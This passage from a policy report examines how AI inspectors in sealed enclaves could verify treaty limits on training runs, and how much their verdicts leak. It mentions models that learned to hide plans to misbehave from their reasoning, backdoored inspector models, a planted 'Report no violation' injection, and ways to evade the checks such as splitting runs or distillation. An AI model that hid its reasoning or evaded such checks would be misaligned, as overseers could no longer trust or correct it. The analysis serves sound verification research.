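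The trial showed that a government body and a company could jointly approve a computation and use an enclave to enforce their decision. It showed much less about protecting secrets, because neither side had any at stake and the researcher could see the model's full design. Beers and Toner concluded that the foundational research was finished and that larger models would mainly need more engineering. Trask and colleagues were more cautious, and called for research into whether the timing of messages between many processors could reveal a company's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had not reached its central goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

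In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and the Singapore institute used its own private prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

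Each side in such a test may also want to hide some of its code. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose that each side black out the sensitive parts, while the enclave confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out, so each side knows that the other's hidden code can't leak its secrets.

This protection was incomplete in the Gemini tests. Google's software relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it all against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. A rival state would be unlikely to accept either condition. Shumailov and colleagues had suggested that an AI model known to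 both sides could read such private code and check it for forbidden behaviour, but called this only a soft guarantee.

Neither enclave trial tested an AI inspector, because the AI model was what was being examined and no second model judged it. AVERI's staff judged Gemini's answers themselves, so far more than one bit left the enclave. But the trials did test parts of the process an AI inspector would need, including joint approval of the code and a machine that holds both sides' data. As in 2024, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power. Two hostile governments would probably need much longer for these steps than the participants in these trials, who all wanted the trials to work.

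Other projects use the same software on material closer to what a treaty inspector would read. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a project with EleutherAI, an AI research group, in which outsiders could investigate a private training dataset without seeing its sensitive contents. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined to run AI evaluations on OpenMined's software and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

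### Cameras instead of files

An AI inspector could also monitor a physical site. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a landlord who wants to know about damage to a business property without watching the tenant at work. At the end of each day, a model reviews the camera recordings and answers YES only if the space is severely damaged. The system notifies both the landlord and the tenant of a YES and otherwise sends them nothing.

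The IAEA keeps cameras in nuclear facilities and has worked on machine learning to help its inspectors review the footage. The software saves labour but doesn't keep the footage secret from the inspectors, who can still view it. A camera system for two rival states would need the landlord's arrangement, in which only the verdict leaves the building.

Cameras could help with the rule on training runs by showing whether someone has brought more chips into a declared data centre. They could not show what the chips were computing, so the states would still need the records. Forethought also imagines robot inspectors that visit offices and interview employees. A robot could inspect rooms that no camera covers, but it would also see many more secrets, and the two states would have to agree on where it may go.

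### How the designs differ

The table compares the designs and the two enclave trials.

| Design or trial | Who picks the AI inspector's model | Where it runs | What leaves | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Capable Model Environment | Both parties | A neutral host's machine, possibly an enclave | One of a few fixed answers | The model's judgement and the machine's isolation |
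| Investigating auditor | Both parties, when they hire it | The auditor's servers | A written report, including how good the access was | The auditor's judgement and the deletion of the data |
| Auditor in a box | Both parties, in the signed plan | An enclave | Whatever the agreed filter allows, which can be one bit | The model and the enclave hardware |
| Prototype for open questions | The researchers chose three open-weight models | An enclave | Written answers, after a check by a second model | Both models and the enclave hardware |
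| 2024 trial with GPT-2 | No AI inspector | An enclave on Microsoft's cloud | The test result | The enclave hardware and the attestation services |
| 2026 tests of Gemini | No AI inspector | An enclave on Google's cloud | The model's answers, to the evaluator | Google, the chip makers and some code nobody else could read |

The party that hosts the enclave can usually turn the machine off, as in the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, but the table leaves this power out. It matters little in a joint test, because both sides notice when no result arrives. But if an inspector sends a message only after a violation, as in the landlord example, the inspecting state can't tell whether the other state is complying or the machine is off. The two states could instead require a signed "no violation" message on fixed dates and treat a missing one as a failed inspection.

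## How much do "violations only" reports still reveal?

The inspecting state learns something even from a routine "no violation" message, because there might have been a violation. Information theory measures this information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the number of bits a program can leak is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. An inspector that can report only "violation" or "no violation" therefore leaks at most one bit each time it runs. If it can also report "unsure" or "error", it has four possible outputs and can leak up to two bits.

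Each yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, so k answers can carry up to k bits. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020) measures leakage by how much an output improves the chance of guessing the secret. On that measure, each bit at most doubles the chance of a correct guess. If a secret has a million equally likely values, 20 well-chosen answers are enough to identify it.

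Most verdicts reveal much less than one bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check. A single guess at a random 64-bit password will almost certainly fail, so the check reveals only about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits on average. Similarly, if the inspecting state thinks there is a 5% chance of a violation, the verdict reveals 0.29 bits on average. "No violation" reveals only 0.07 bits because the inspecting state expected it, while "violation" reveals 4.3 bits. A single verdict can exceed one bit because the one-bit limit applies to the average.

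Written answers could reveal far more. Duddu and He fixed the length of every answer to a single question at 48 tokens so that the time taken would not depend on the content. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, such an answer could in theory carry almost 800 bits.

Cryptography can't reduce what a report reveals. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for duty. A zero-knowledge proof could convince the employer that confidential data supports the assessment without showing the data, but the employer would still learn whatever the assessment reveals.

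### Seven questions about one training run

Suppose the inspecting state knows from other evidence that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The true figure is 6 × 10^25, so the run is lawful and its owner doesn't have to declare it. The inspecting state may choose its own yes-or-no questions. It repeatedly asks whether the run exceeded a threshold, each time setting the threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

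| Did the run use more than this? (× 10^25 operations) | Answer | Remaining range (× 10^25 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 1 to 10 |
| 3.16 | Yes | 3.16 to 10 |
| 5.62 | Yes | 5.62 to 10 |
| 7.50 | No | 5.62 to 7.50 |
| 6.49 | No | 5.62 to 6.49 |
| 6.04 | No | 5.62 to 6.04 |
| 5.83 | Yes | 5.83 to 6.04 |

At the start, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. After seven questions, each of which the inspector answers with at most one bit, the ratio is 100^(1/128), or about 1.04, so the inspecting state knows the size of the run to within about 4%.

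Only the first question concerned the agreement. From the other six, the inspecting state learned how much computing power its rival had put into a lawful project. Repeating the first question six times would have revealed nothing new. The right to choose the questions therefore matters as much as the format of the answers, and a treaty that fixes only the format gives the inspected state only partial protection.

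### Silence, alarms and faults

If an inspector reports only violations, and both states know that it is running, silence means "no violation". Silence also confirms that the other state's list of declared runs is complete. A state that is behind in AI might prefer to keep its rival unsure whether its list is complete, but the agreement can't work unless the state reveals this.

A violation report has to reveal more to be useful. Pointing to one suspicious record among 100,000, as Cankaya's design allows, reveals about 17 bits of information. That much disclosure seems fair when a state has broken the rules, but a false alarm reveals the same amount about an honest state, which may then disclose more during an appeal.

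The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a sender who can choose what to leak will use even a tiny channel to leak the most damaging fact.

Faults can leak information. In Cankaya's design, each state has its own trusted computer in the inspection room, and nothing leaves the room unless the two computers agree. Suppose the inspecting state has secretly programmed its computer to give a wrong answer whenever the records mention a certain project. If they do mention it, the two answers conflict, the system withholds the verdict, and the inspecting state learns that the project exists.

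Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes that the states agree on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate if the rate goes higher. The limit has to be very low, because the choice of which inspections fail also carries information. With at most two faults in 100 inspections, there are 5,051 possible patterns of success and failure, enough to encode about 12 bits.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) concludes that when AI systems question each other under supervision, even an accurate transcript can gradually disclose a secret. It says overseers should also count what aborted exchanges reveal. An investigating auditor of the kind Forethought describes would have this problem if the inspecting state could read its exchanges with the inspected party.

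All these leaks would remain if the machine worked perfectly. Side channels, such as power use, are a separate problem with the hardware.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to write every question into the checking specification before inspections begin. If the inspecting state had to fix seven evenly spaced thresholds in advance, it could only place the run in one of eight bands, with the top of each band about 1.8 times its bottom. That is much less precise than 4%, because the state couldn't choose each question based on the last answer.

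The inspected state should still reject questions that have no clear connection to the rule, even if each allows only a yes or no. Otherwise, the inspecting state could divide the range into 128 narrow bands and ask whether the run falls in any of the odd-numbered ones. Seven fixed questions of this type would locate the run as precisely as the seven in the table.

A fixed list also prevents the inspector from following up an unexpected clue. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the parties could give the trusted party limited authority to choose which queries to run. Two rival states would then have to revisit who controls that choice.

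A query budget gives the inspecting state some freedom to ask questions but limits how many it can ask. Ten extra yes-or-no questions a year can reveal at most ten bits of information. However, a covert cheater can wait until the inspecting state has used up its budget. The states could avoid this by running the treaty's own question on a fixed schedule and applying the budget only to extra questions.

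Aggregation floors, like the minimum group of three in the auditor in a box, hide individuals in a total. They work poorly for violations because a single undeclared run is a group of one, so the floor would suppress it. They can also fail when the inspector answers repeated questions. If it releases a count for ten data centres and another for nine of them, subtraction gives the figure for the tenth.

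Delaying reports also reduces the number of bits they reveal. A single quarterly verdict on whether any violation occurred reveals at most one bit, while 90 daily verdicts could reveal 90. Cankaya also suggests releasing reports in batches or at random times, so their timing doesn't carry a message. But Daley points out that a monitor that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The three 40-day jobs pass the threshold on day 116 and finish on day 120. With reports every 90 days from the start of the first job, the alarm would come on day 180, two months after the model was ready.

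Differential privacy adds random noise to a result to limit how much any one record can affect it. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the record. The values of ε add up over repeated questions, so differential privacy needs a budget too.

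Noise makes statistics only slightly less accurate. Suppose two states publish how many of 1,000 jobs in a data centre were training runs, with ε set to 1. The standard method adds noise that shifts the count by more than three only about 5% of the time. An error of three rarely matters in a count of several hundred.

Differential privacy adds noise to an inspector's output so that no single record changes it much. A verdict has only two values, so any noise that changes a correct verdict makes it wrong. The strength of the privacy protection is set by ε, with lower values hiding more. If one record can decide the verdict, an inspector with ε at 1 must give the wrong answer at least 27% of the time, which means about 27 false accusations in a hundred inspections of a state that always complied. To be right 99% of the time, the inspector would need an ε of about 4.6, which hides very little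 because the correct verdict is then 99 times as likely as the wrong one. Limiting the effect of any single record also conflicts with the purpose of inspection, because a single record may be the only evidence of an undeclared run.

### What the inspecting state gives away

A fixed list of questions protects the inspected state's secrets but exposes some of the inspecting state's. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe this conflict in outside tests of companies' AI models. They call it a mutual privacy problem when each party needs information that the other wants to keep private. A company that sees the test questions could train its model on them. If it knows how the evaluator will score the answers, it could build the model to score well. Questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may also be sensitive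 in themselves.

If a state asks about one 40-day job among a rival's thousands, the rival may suspect an informant. In Cankaya's design, the inspected state supplies the records, so it sees which ones the other side has chosen. Random choices don't reveal what the inspecting state suspects, so it could hide one suspicious record among 299 random ones and ask for a single verdict on all 300. This would become less effective if batch after batch included records from the same job.

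In *COD-ssi* (2026), a scheme for digital identity credentials, the holder of a credential can't see which items the other party requests but can still limit how many. Two states could do something similar by signing a list of 100 permitted questions, from which the inspecting state secretly picks ten a year. The inspected state could then work out the worst that any ten answers might reveal, without knowing what its rival suspects.

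The machine would also have to hide which records it reads, or its operator could guess the question. Duddu and He's method does this by reading every record, which adds a lot of overhead. When they answered questions from five parties in one pass, the overhead per party fell to about 42% of the overhead for one party alone. A longer list of possible questions also gives a cheating state more to prepare for, unless the same disguise would satisfy them all.

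### Better AI on both sides

Daley argues that better AI analysis improves both detection and spying. Even a series of narrow reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better systems. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other state asks for more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

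This argument is persuasive when the monitor receives logs or chip inventories, because a better analyst can get more out of the same files. It is weaker when an AI inspector releases only a verdict, because ten one-bit verdicts add at most ten bits to what the rival already knows, however good its analysts are. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives the relevant measure, conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. A better model inside the sealed machine can make the verdict more accurate without making it longer, so detection can improve without raising the limit on disclosure.

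Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but adds that no safeguard on inspections can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Those sources can make a single yes-or-no answer more valuable. For example, if satellite images have narrowed a secret project's location to two sites, one answer could identify the correct site.

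The limit also covers only the messages that the states remember to count. In Cankaya's design, hashes leave the data centre continuously, one for each group of network packets. Unless the system sends them at a constant rate, their number would probably show how busy the data centre is. Cankaya also considers letting the inspecting state see labels for the hashes, such as one showing that a certain stretch contains the answer to a user's request. The labels would help the inspecting state choose what to check, but would also let it count the requests. Over a year, this traffic could reveal far more about a laboratory's work patterns than the verdicts do.

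Political pressure for a larger query budget could also restart the cycle that Daley describes. He proposes that a technical body measure what repeated queries reveal when combined with other data, and that any new demand for access be based on those tests. For the run in the table, an eighth threshold question would narrow the estimate from about 4% to about 2% but would not help determine whether the run broke the rule.

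## How is a treaty or regulation turned into something a machine can check?

A fixed list of questions protects secrets only if the two states can write it, and some agreements are much easier to turn into questions than others. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, specifies exactly what complies, while a standard requires judgment. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a grocery store that must clean up spills within a reasonable time. No law fixes the number of minutes, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how long stores usually take and partly on how long they should take.

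Treaties and regulations use both rules and standards. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set a rule that inspectors could check by counting: each side was allowed 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is also a rule. The Act sets a standard, too, by requiring the training data of high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible.

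The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is particularly hard to turn into rules a machine can check. It bans toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. A factory can use thiodiglycol to make ink, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step, so the same drum of it may be lawful or part of a weapon depending on what its owner intends.

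The convention also lists particular chemicals and sets quantities above which states must declare some of them. A machine could check those lists easily, but lists go out of date. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, were not listed until 2020, although the general purpose criterion already made them illegal as weapons. An AI inspector could help apply that criterion by comparing an ink factory's purchases with its sales. If the factory bought ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink required, the purchases would not fit the stated purpose. Even matching quantities, though, would be very weak evidence of the owner's intentions.

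### Writing the rule on training runs

A machine can't apply a rule such as "No training run above 10^26 operations may take place undeclared" until the two states define its terms.

The rule's drafters could count every addition and multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers. They would then have to choose whether to count the operations that training needs or those that the chips perform. Training a standard language model with N parameters on D tokens needs about 6ND operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which raises the chips' total to about 8ND. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, training needs 7.9 × 10^25 operations, while the chips perform 1.06 × 10^26. The chips' total is probably the better choice because hardware records can show it, and the formula can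 serve as a cross-check.

"Training" needs a definition too. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and then adjusting their parameters according to which attempts succeed. Generating the attempts can take more computing power than making the adjustments, so a specification that counts only the adjustments could miss most of the computing power used in the run.

To define one run, the states can trace where each job's starting parameters came from. Let c(j) be the operations that job j used, and A(j) the set of earlier jobs whose parameters it inherited, directly or through other jobs. The total for job j is

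T(j) = c(j) + Σ c(i), summed over every job i in A(j)

A declaration could be a signed notice that reaches the other state before T(j) passes 10^26 and identifies the cluster and the planned total.

Chip logs record how long and how fast each job ran. Storage logs record which files it loaded and saved, and a joint register holds the declarations. If one job loaded exactly the file that an earlier job saved, the hashes match and ordinary code can link the two jobs. But converting the file to another format, or adding a little noise to the parameters, changes the hash completely while leaving the model almost the same.

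The AI model reads the scripts, logs and engineers' notes for each pair of jobs that might be linked. It answers one question: "Did job B start from parameters that job A produced, or from a converted, edited or averaged copy of them?" It may answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Code then adds up the totals, checks the register and issues the verdict. Allowing a third verdict, "cannot determine", raises the maximum an inspection can leak from one bit to about 1.6 bits.

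The table applies this specification to the 20,000-chip cluster.

| Case | Highest total T(j) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-day job that starts from random parameters | 5.2 × 10^25 | No violation |
| Three 40-day jobs, each continuing the last, with no declaration | 1.04 × 10^26 | Violation |
| The same three jobs, declared on day 100 | 1.04 × 10^26 | No violation |
| The same three jobs, declared on day 118 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Violation, because the total passed the limit on day 116 |
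| The same three jobs, undeclared, with no record of where the second job's parameters came from | 6.9 × 10^25 or 1.04 × 10^26 | Cannot determine |
| Two linked 40-day jobs, then a third that trains a new model on answers written by the second job's model | 6.9 × 10^25 | No violation |

### Two loopholes

Adding up inherited operations stops developers from evading the limit by splitting a run into several jobs, but it can also flag people who did nothing suspicious. Suppose a company takes a lawful, undeclared model that used 9.99 × 10^25 operations and adapts it to its own documents with another 2 × 10^23. That job would take the whole cluster less than six hours, yet it brings the total above 10^26. The states could exempt jobs below 10^24 operations, but a cheat could then split a run into pieces just below that size. The exemption would therefore need a limit on the total operations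 across exempt jobs.

The last row of the table shows a loophole that is harder to close. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The new model can gain much of the old one's ability without inheriting any parameters, so it counts as a separate run under the specification. The states could also count inherited training data, but the web contains so much text written by AI models that almost every new model would then inherit operations from many others.

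A narrower wording would count only data that one job generated for the purpose of training another. That would cover distillation, but the inspector would have to judge purpose, as it would under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The states could instead count the earlier job if its model generated more than 10% of the new training data. Code could probably check that if the records were good, but a state that knew the threshold could avoid the rule by keeping the share at 9%.

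### A rule about meaning

Some rules contain no number, such as a ban on training against a model's visible reasoning. Two states might agree to such a ban because many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice plans to misbehave. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, cites experiments in which developers penalised such plans during training and the models learned to hide them.

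Code can check whether the program that scores a model's answers also receives the model's reasoning. But a developer may have a harmless motive for scoring the reasoning. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalising the mixture would make the text easier to read. A developer could also suppress bad reasoning without scoring it, by deleting examples of it from the training data.

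The states could forbid developers from using a model's reasoning to set scores or choose training examples. This rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would ban harmless uses too. If the states banned only training that hides misbehaviour, the inspector would have to work out the developers' purpose from code and messages. A compromise would be a broad ban with a short list of exceptions, such as penalties for excessive length or mixed languages. The inspector would then only have to decide whether a scoring instruction fits an exception.

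### Code, prompts and hybrids

Programmers have been writing laws as code for decades. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program. It could work out whether someone was a citizen from facts about their birth and parents, but it had to rely on the user's judgment for phrases such as "good character". Code suits the parts of an agreement that the parties can define completely, because either side can read it and the same facts always produce the same result.

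A prompt can include a rule's vague phrases, and a detailed prompt gives the parties more to check than "Is this a violation?" does. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a prompt for GPT-5.2 that divides a legal decision into steps. The model identifies the legal question and the provisions that might apply, then matches the facts to each element of those provisions and marks any element the facts don't support. It also compares similar provisions and rejects those whose elements are missing. In one test, the prompt tells the model to separate the facts of the case from any instructions hidden in them. This would matter if an engineer's notes contained the sentence "Report no violation."

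The specification for training runs combines the two. In such a hybrid, code should also derive the verdict from the model's answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as judges, found that a model's stated decision occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it. If a model's answer is that all three jobs are linked but its verdict is "no violation", code that uses only the answer still gives the right verdict. The code's verdict can still be wrong if the model is wrong about the link.

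### How consistently models read legal text

Models seem to do best with fixed rules. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner. In one experiment, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes. In an earlier experiment, described in *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent and, unlike the judges, was not swayed by a sympathetic defendant. Although Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness in a judge, it is mostly an advantage in an inspector that answers one narrow question.

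Closer cases produce less consistent answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models that are now old. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models switched sides on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. In one case, all three alternated on whether a restriction met a legal standard. The two states could fix the software's random choices so that the inspector always gave the same answer to the same file, but this would only hide how close the decision was. A more honest design would run the question 20 times and return "cannot determine" when the answers differ.

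Changing the wording of a question can also change the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same decision every time. Three models gave the same answer for all 138 disputes to the plainest version of the question.

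That result makes current models look worse than they probably are. Most of the 15 were small or had received little training beyond predicting text, and some of the questions contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same decision for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. With the best wording, its answers could predict the majority view of human respondents 83% of the time. Even so, two states should test every reasonable wording of their question before they sign, because otherwise either state could propose the wording that favours it.

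Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law leaves to judgment. Each person gave either a reasonable amount or an ideal one, and the models gave only reasonable amounts. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied much less. For example, nearly all the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies. The median answer for how long an immigrant should be detained before deportation was 90 days among models and 10 among people. A panel of different models could therefore be unanimous and still share a bias. If the bias towards governments extends to treaties, it might favour the inspected state.

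Decided cases are an imperfect test of a model's legal judgment. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, notes that a prediction can differ from the court's decision because the case was ambiguous. Rival states would do better to write test cases whose answers they already agree on, and keep a separate set for cases on which they disagree.

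They would also have to test the inspector in each of their languages. Patel and colleagues and Purushothama and colleagues used English, so their results don't show whether a model would reach the same verdict from English and Chinese versions of a rule. Human lawyers have this problem too. The English text of the International Court of Justice's statute refers to temporary measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The court didn't settle that such measures are binding until 2001. Two states could run every inspection in both languages and treat a disagreement as "cannot determine".

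### Treaty-following agents and automated compliance

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent violations instead of detecting them. States would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to obey their government unless an instruction would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the provisions its plan might breach and consider the plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if the risk exceeded an agreed level. An agent running the 20,000-chip cluster would refuse to continue the third 40-day job past the limit until its government had declared the run.

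Treaty-following AI agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but each state would still have to verify that its rival was using them. A government could also give the forbidden job to a different agent or a human engineer. And an agent's explanation of its legal reasoning may not match how it reached its conclusion. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how lawyers identify customary international law. But when pressed about their own answers, the models turned out to have relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by nonprofits. The paper accepts that current agents are too unreliable for this role, and suggests that states could test agents until both sides accept their conclusions, even if neither can verify the reasoning.

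*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes something closer to an AI inspector for laws such as the EU AI Act. An automated "Inspector" checks an AI system against the regulations and a "Mechanic" repairs any breach, repeating the process until the system complies. The Inspector might be a language model, a rule-based program or a set of tests. It needs complete, current and verifiable information about the system, including its intended use, which determines which parts of the Act apply.

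Marino and Lane's Inspector can't report only "non-compliant", because the Mechanic must be told which dataset breaks which provision. That detail conflicts with the purpose of a narrow verdict. Marino and Lane acknowledge that an Inspector run by an outside regulator may not have enough access to provide it. For two rival states, the inspector could send the full diagnosis to the inspected state and only the verdict to the other. This would let an honest state correct its mistakes, but it would also show a cheating state how it was detected.

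Marino and Lane consider passing a system that breaks the law an especially serious error, so they prioritize catching violations over avoiding false alarms. Two rival states might weigh these errors differently, since a false accusation could end their agreement.

### Who settles an ambiguity?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters must start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties and how the parties have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result is absurd, they may consult the negotiating records under Article 32.

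These rules help but don't settle whether distillation counts as one training run or two. In ordinary usage, training two models sounds like two runs. If the preamble says that each state should know about every model that took more than 10^26 operations to create, the treaty's purpose is a reason to count them together. The other state might reply that the negotiators discussed distillation and deliberately left it out. An AI model could write a convincing argument for either side. But *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls legal interpretation by current models "an attractive facade with nothing behind it", because fluent text alone doesn't make an interpretation legitimate. This objection applies less to an inspector that answers a narrow question whose wording both states have signed than to one with general authority to interpret the treaty.

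Article 31 also allows the parties to give a term a special meaning. The states could therefore make the checking specification part of the treaty and say that its definition of "training run" overrides the ordinary one. They should also restrict the inspector to an archive of documents that both have signed. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a state could plant false evidence of how countries have applied a treaty, and cites a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models.

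No definition covers every case, so the proposal recommends a human tribunal that rules on real disputes and on hypothetical ones in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar body, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. A tribunal for training runs could rule on distillation before anyone tried it. The ruling would become a test case for the inspector, and any resulting change to the specification would need both states' approval.

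### Can a treaty stay deliberately vague?

Sometimes states can agree on a text only because it is vague. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The United States took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, while the Soviet Union said it meant non-military. Both signed without having to give up their interpretations.

Suppose two states agree to use large training runs only for peaceful purposes. Diplomats might avoid defining "peaceful purposes" for decades, but an AI inspector would have to interpret it the first time it examined a model trained to plan military supply routes. Copying the vague phrase into the inspector's prompt wouldn't preserve the compromise. If the inspector used an open-weight model, each state could test its own copy on that case before signing and see which interpretation the model applied. The state that disliked the result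 would demand different wording, and the two would then have the argument that the vague phrase had let them avoid.

The states could instead limit the inspector to cases they agree on, such as a model trained to guide missiles at cities, and send the rest to the tribunal. Posner wants a person, not a model, to decide the closest legal cases, "so we can argue about it". The treaty could then stay vague, but the inspector would give no assurance about the disputed cases. Each referral would also reveal that the inspected state had a project that might be military.

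## How could rivals agree on which model to trust?

The checking specification has to name a model, and the companies that make the strongest models are based in the rival states. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by how much their makers disclose. Its examples of closed models, which outsiders can use but not examine, are all American (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), and its examples of open-weight models are all Chinese (Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM). If the United States and China chose from these lists, one of them would have to accept an inspector built by the other's companies.

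Each state would also worry that any candidate model would miss violations when the state inspects its rival, and that it would raise false alarms or leak information when the rival inspects the state. Both states might believe that nobody had rigged a weak model from a neutral country, but it could still miss the three 40-day jobs.

### An existing open-weight model

The two states could start using an existing open-weight model almost at once. Each could test its own copy in advance, and a hash would confirm that the sealed machine had loaded the same file. *Auditor in a box* requires a model that can classify records faithfully and that both sides can examine. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, which describes a similar protocol for monitoring chat logs, also uses an open-source model.

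The main objection is that a model's parameters don't show how it was produced. Makers of open-weight models often keep some of their data and methods secret, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that some preferences are hard or impossible to detect without testing the particular subject. A model could be fair about history and economics but lenient towards training runs at certain laboratories. Its maker could also have planted a backdoor. Either state could also use its own copy to practise evading the inspector.

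The states could reduce the risk of rigging by choosing a model that its maker published before the negotiations began. The maker would have had little reason to rig it for inspecting training runs, and the states could use the hash of the published file to check that nobody had changed it since. But the longer the talks lasted, the further the model would fall behind newer ones.

### A jointly trained model

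The states could instead train the inspector together, on data and code that both have approved, and keep a record that proves they used nothing else. Such a record is hard to check because the same program can produce slightly different models on different chips. Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips split long sums in different ways, so a state that repeated the training on other chips would get a slightly different model and couldn't tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference.

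Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, for about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 processors. They fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the training data. They published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a copy of the model from every 100th step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit.

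This precision made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. Partly because of the cost, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with OLMo's 31.9. Gensyn's software for getting identical results on different chips is also proprietary, and rival states could hardly accept that.

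States could bear the overhead more easily than most companies. Two rival states could each run the entire training on their own chips and compare hashes after every step, so neither would rely on the other's machines. By the 6ND rule, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations. With a fivefold overhead, that would occupy a 20,000-chip cluster in each state for about five weeks. But Donaghy and colleagues measured the overhead on at most 48 processors, so it could be quite different on a cluster that large.

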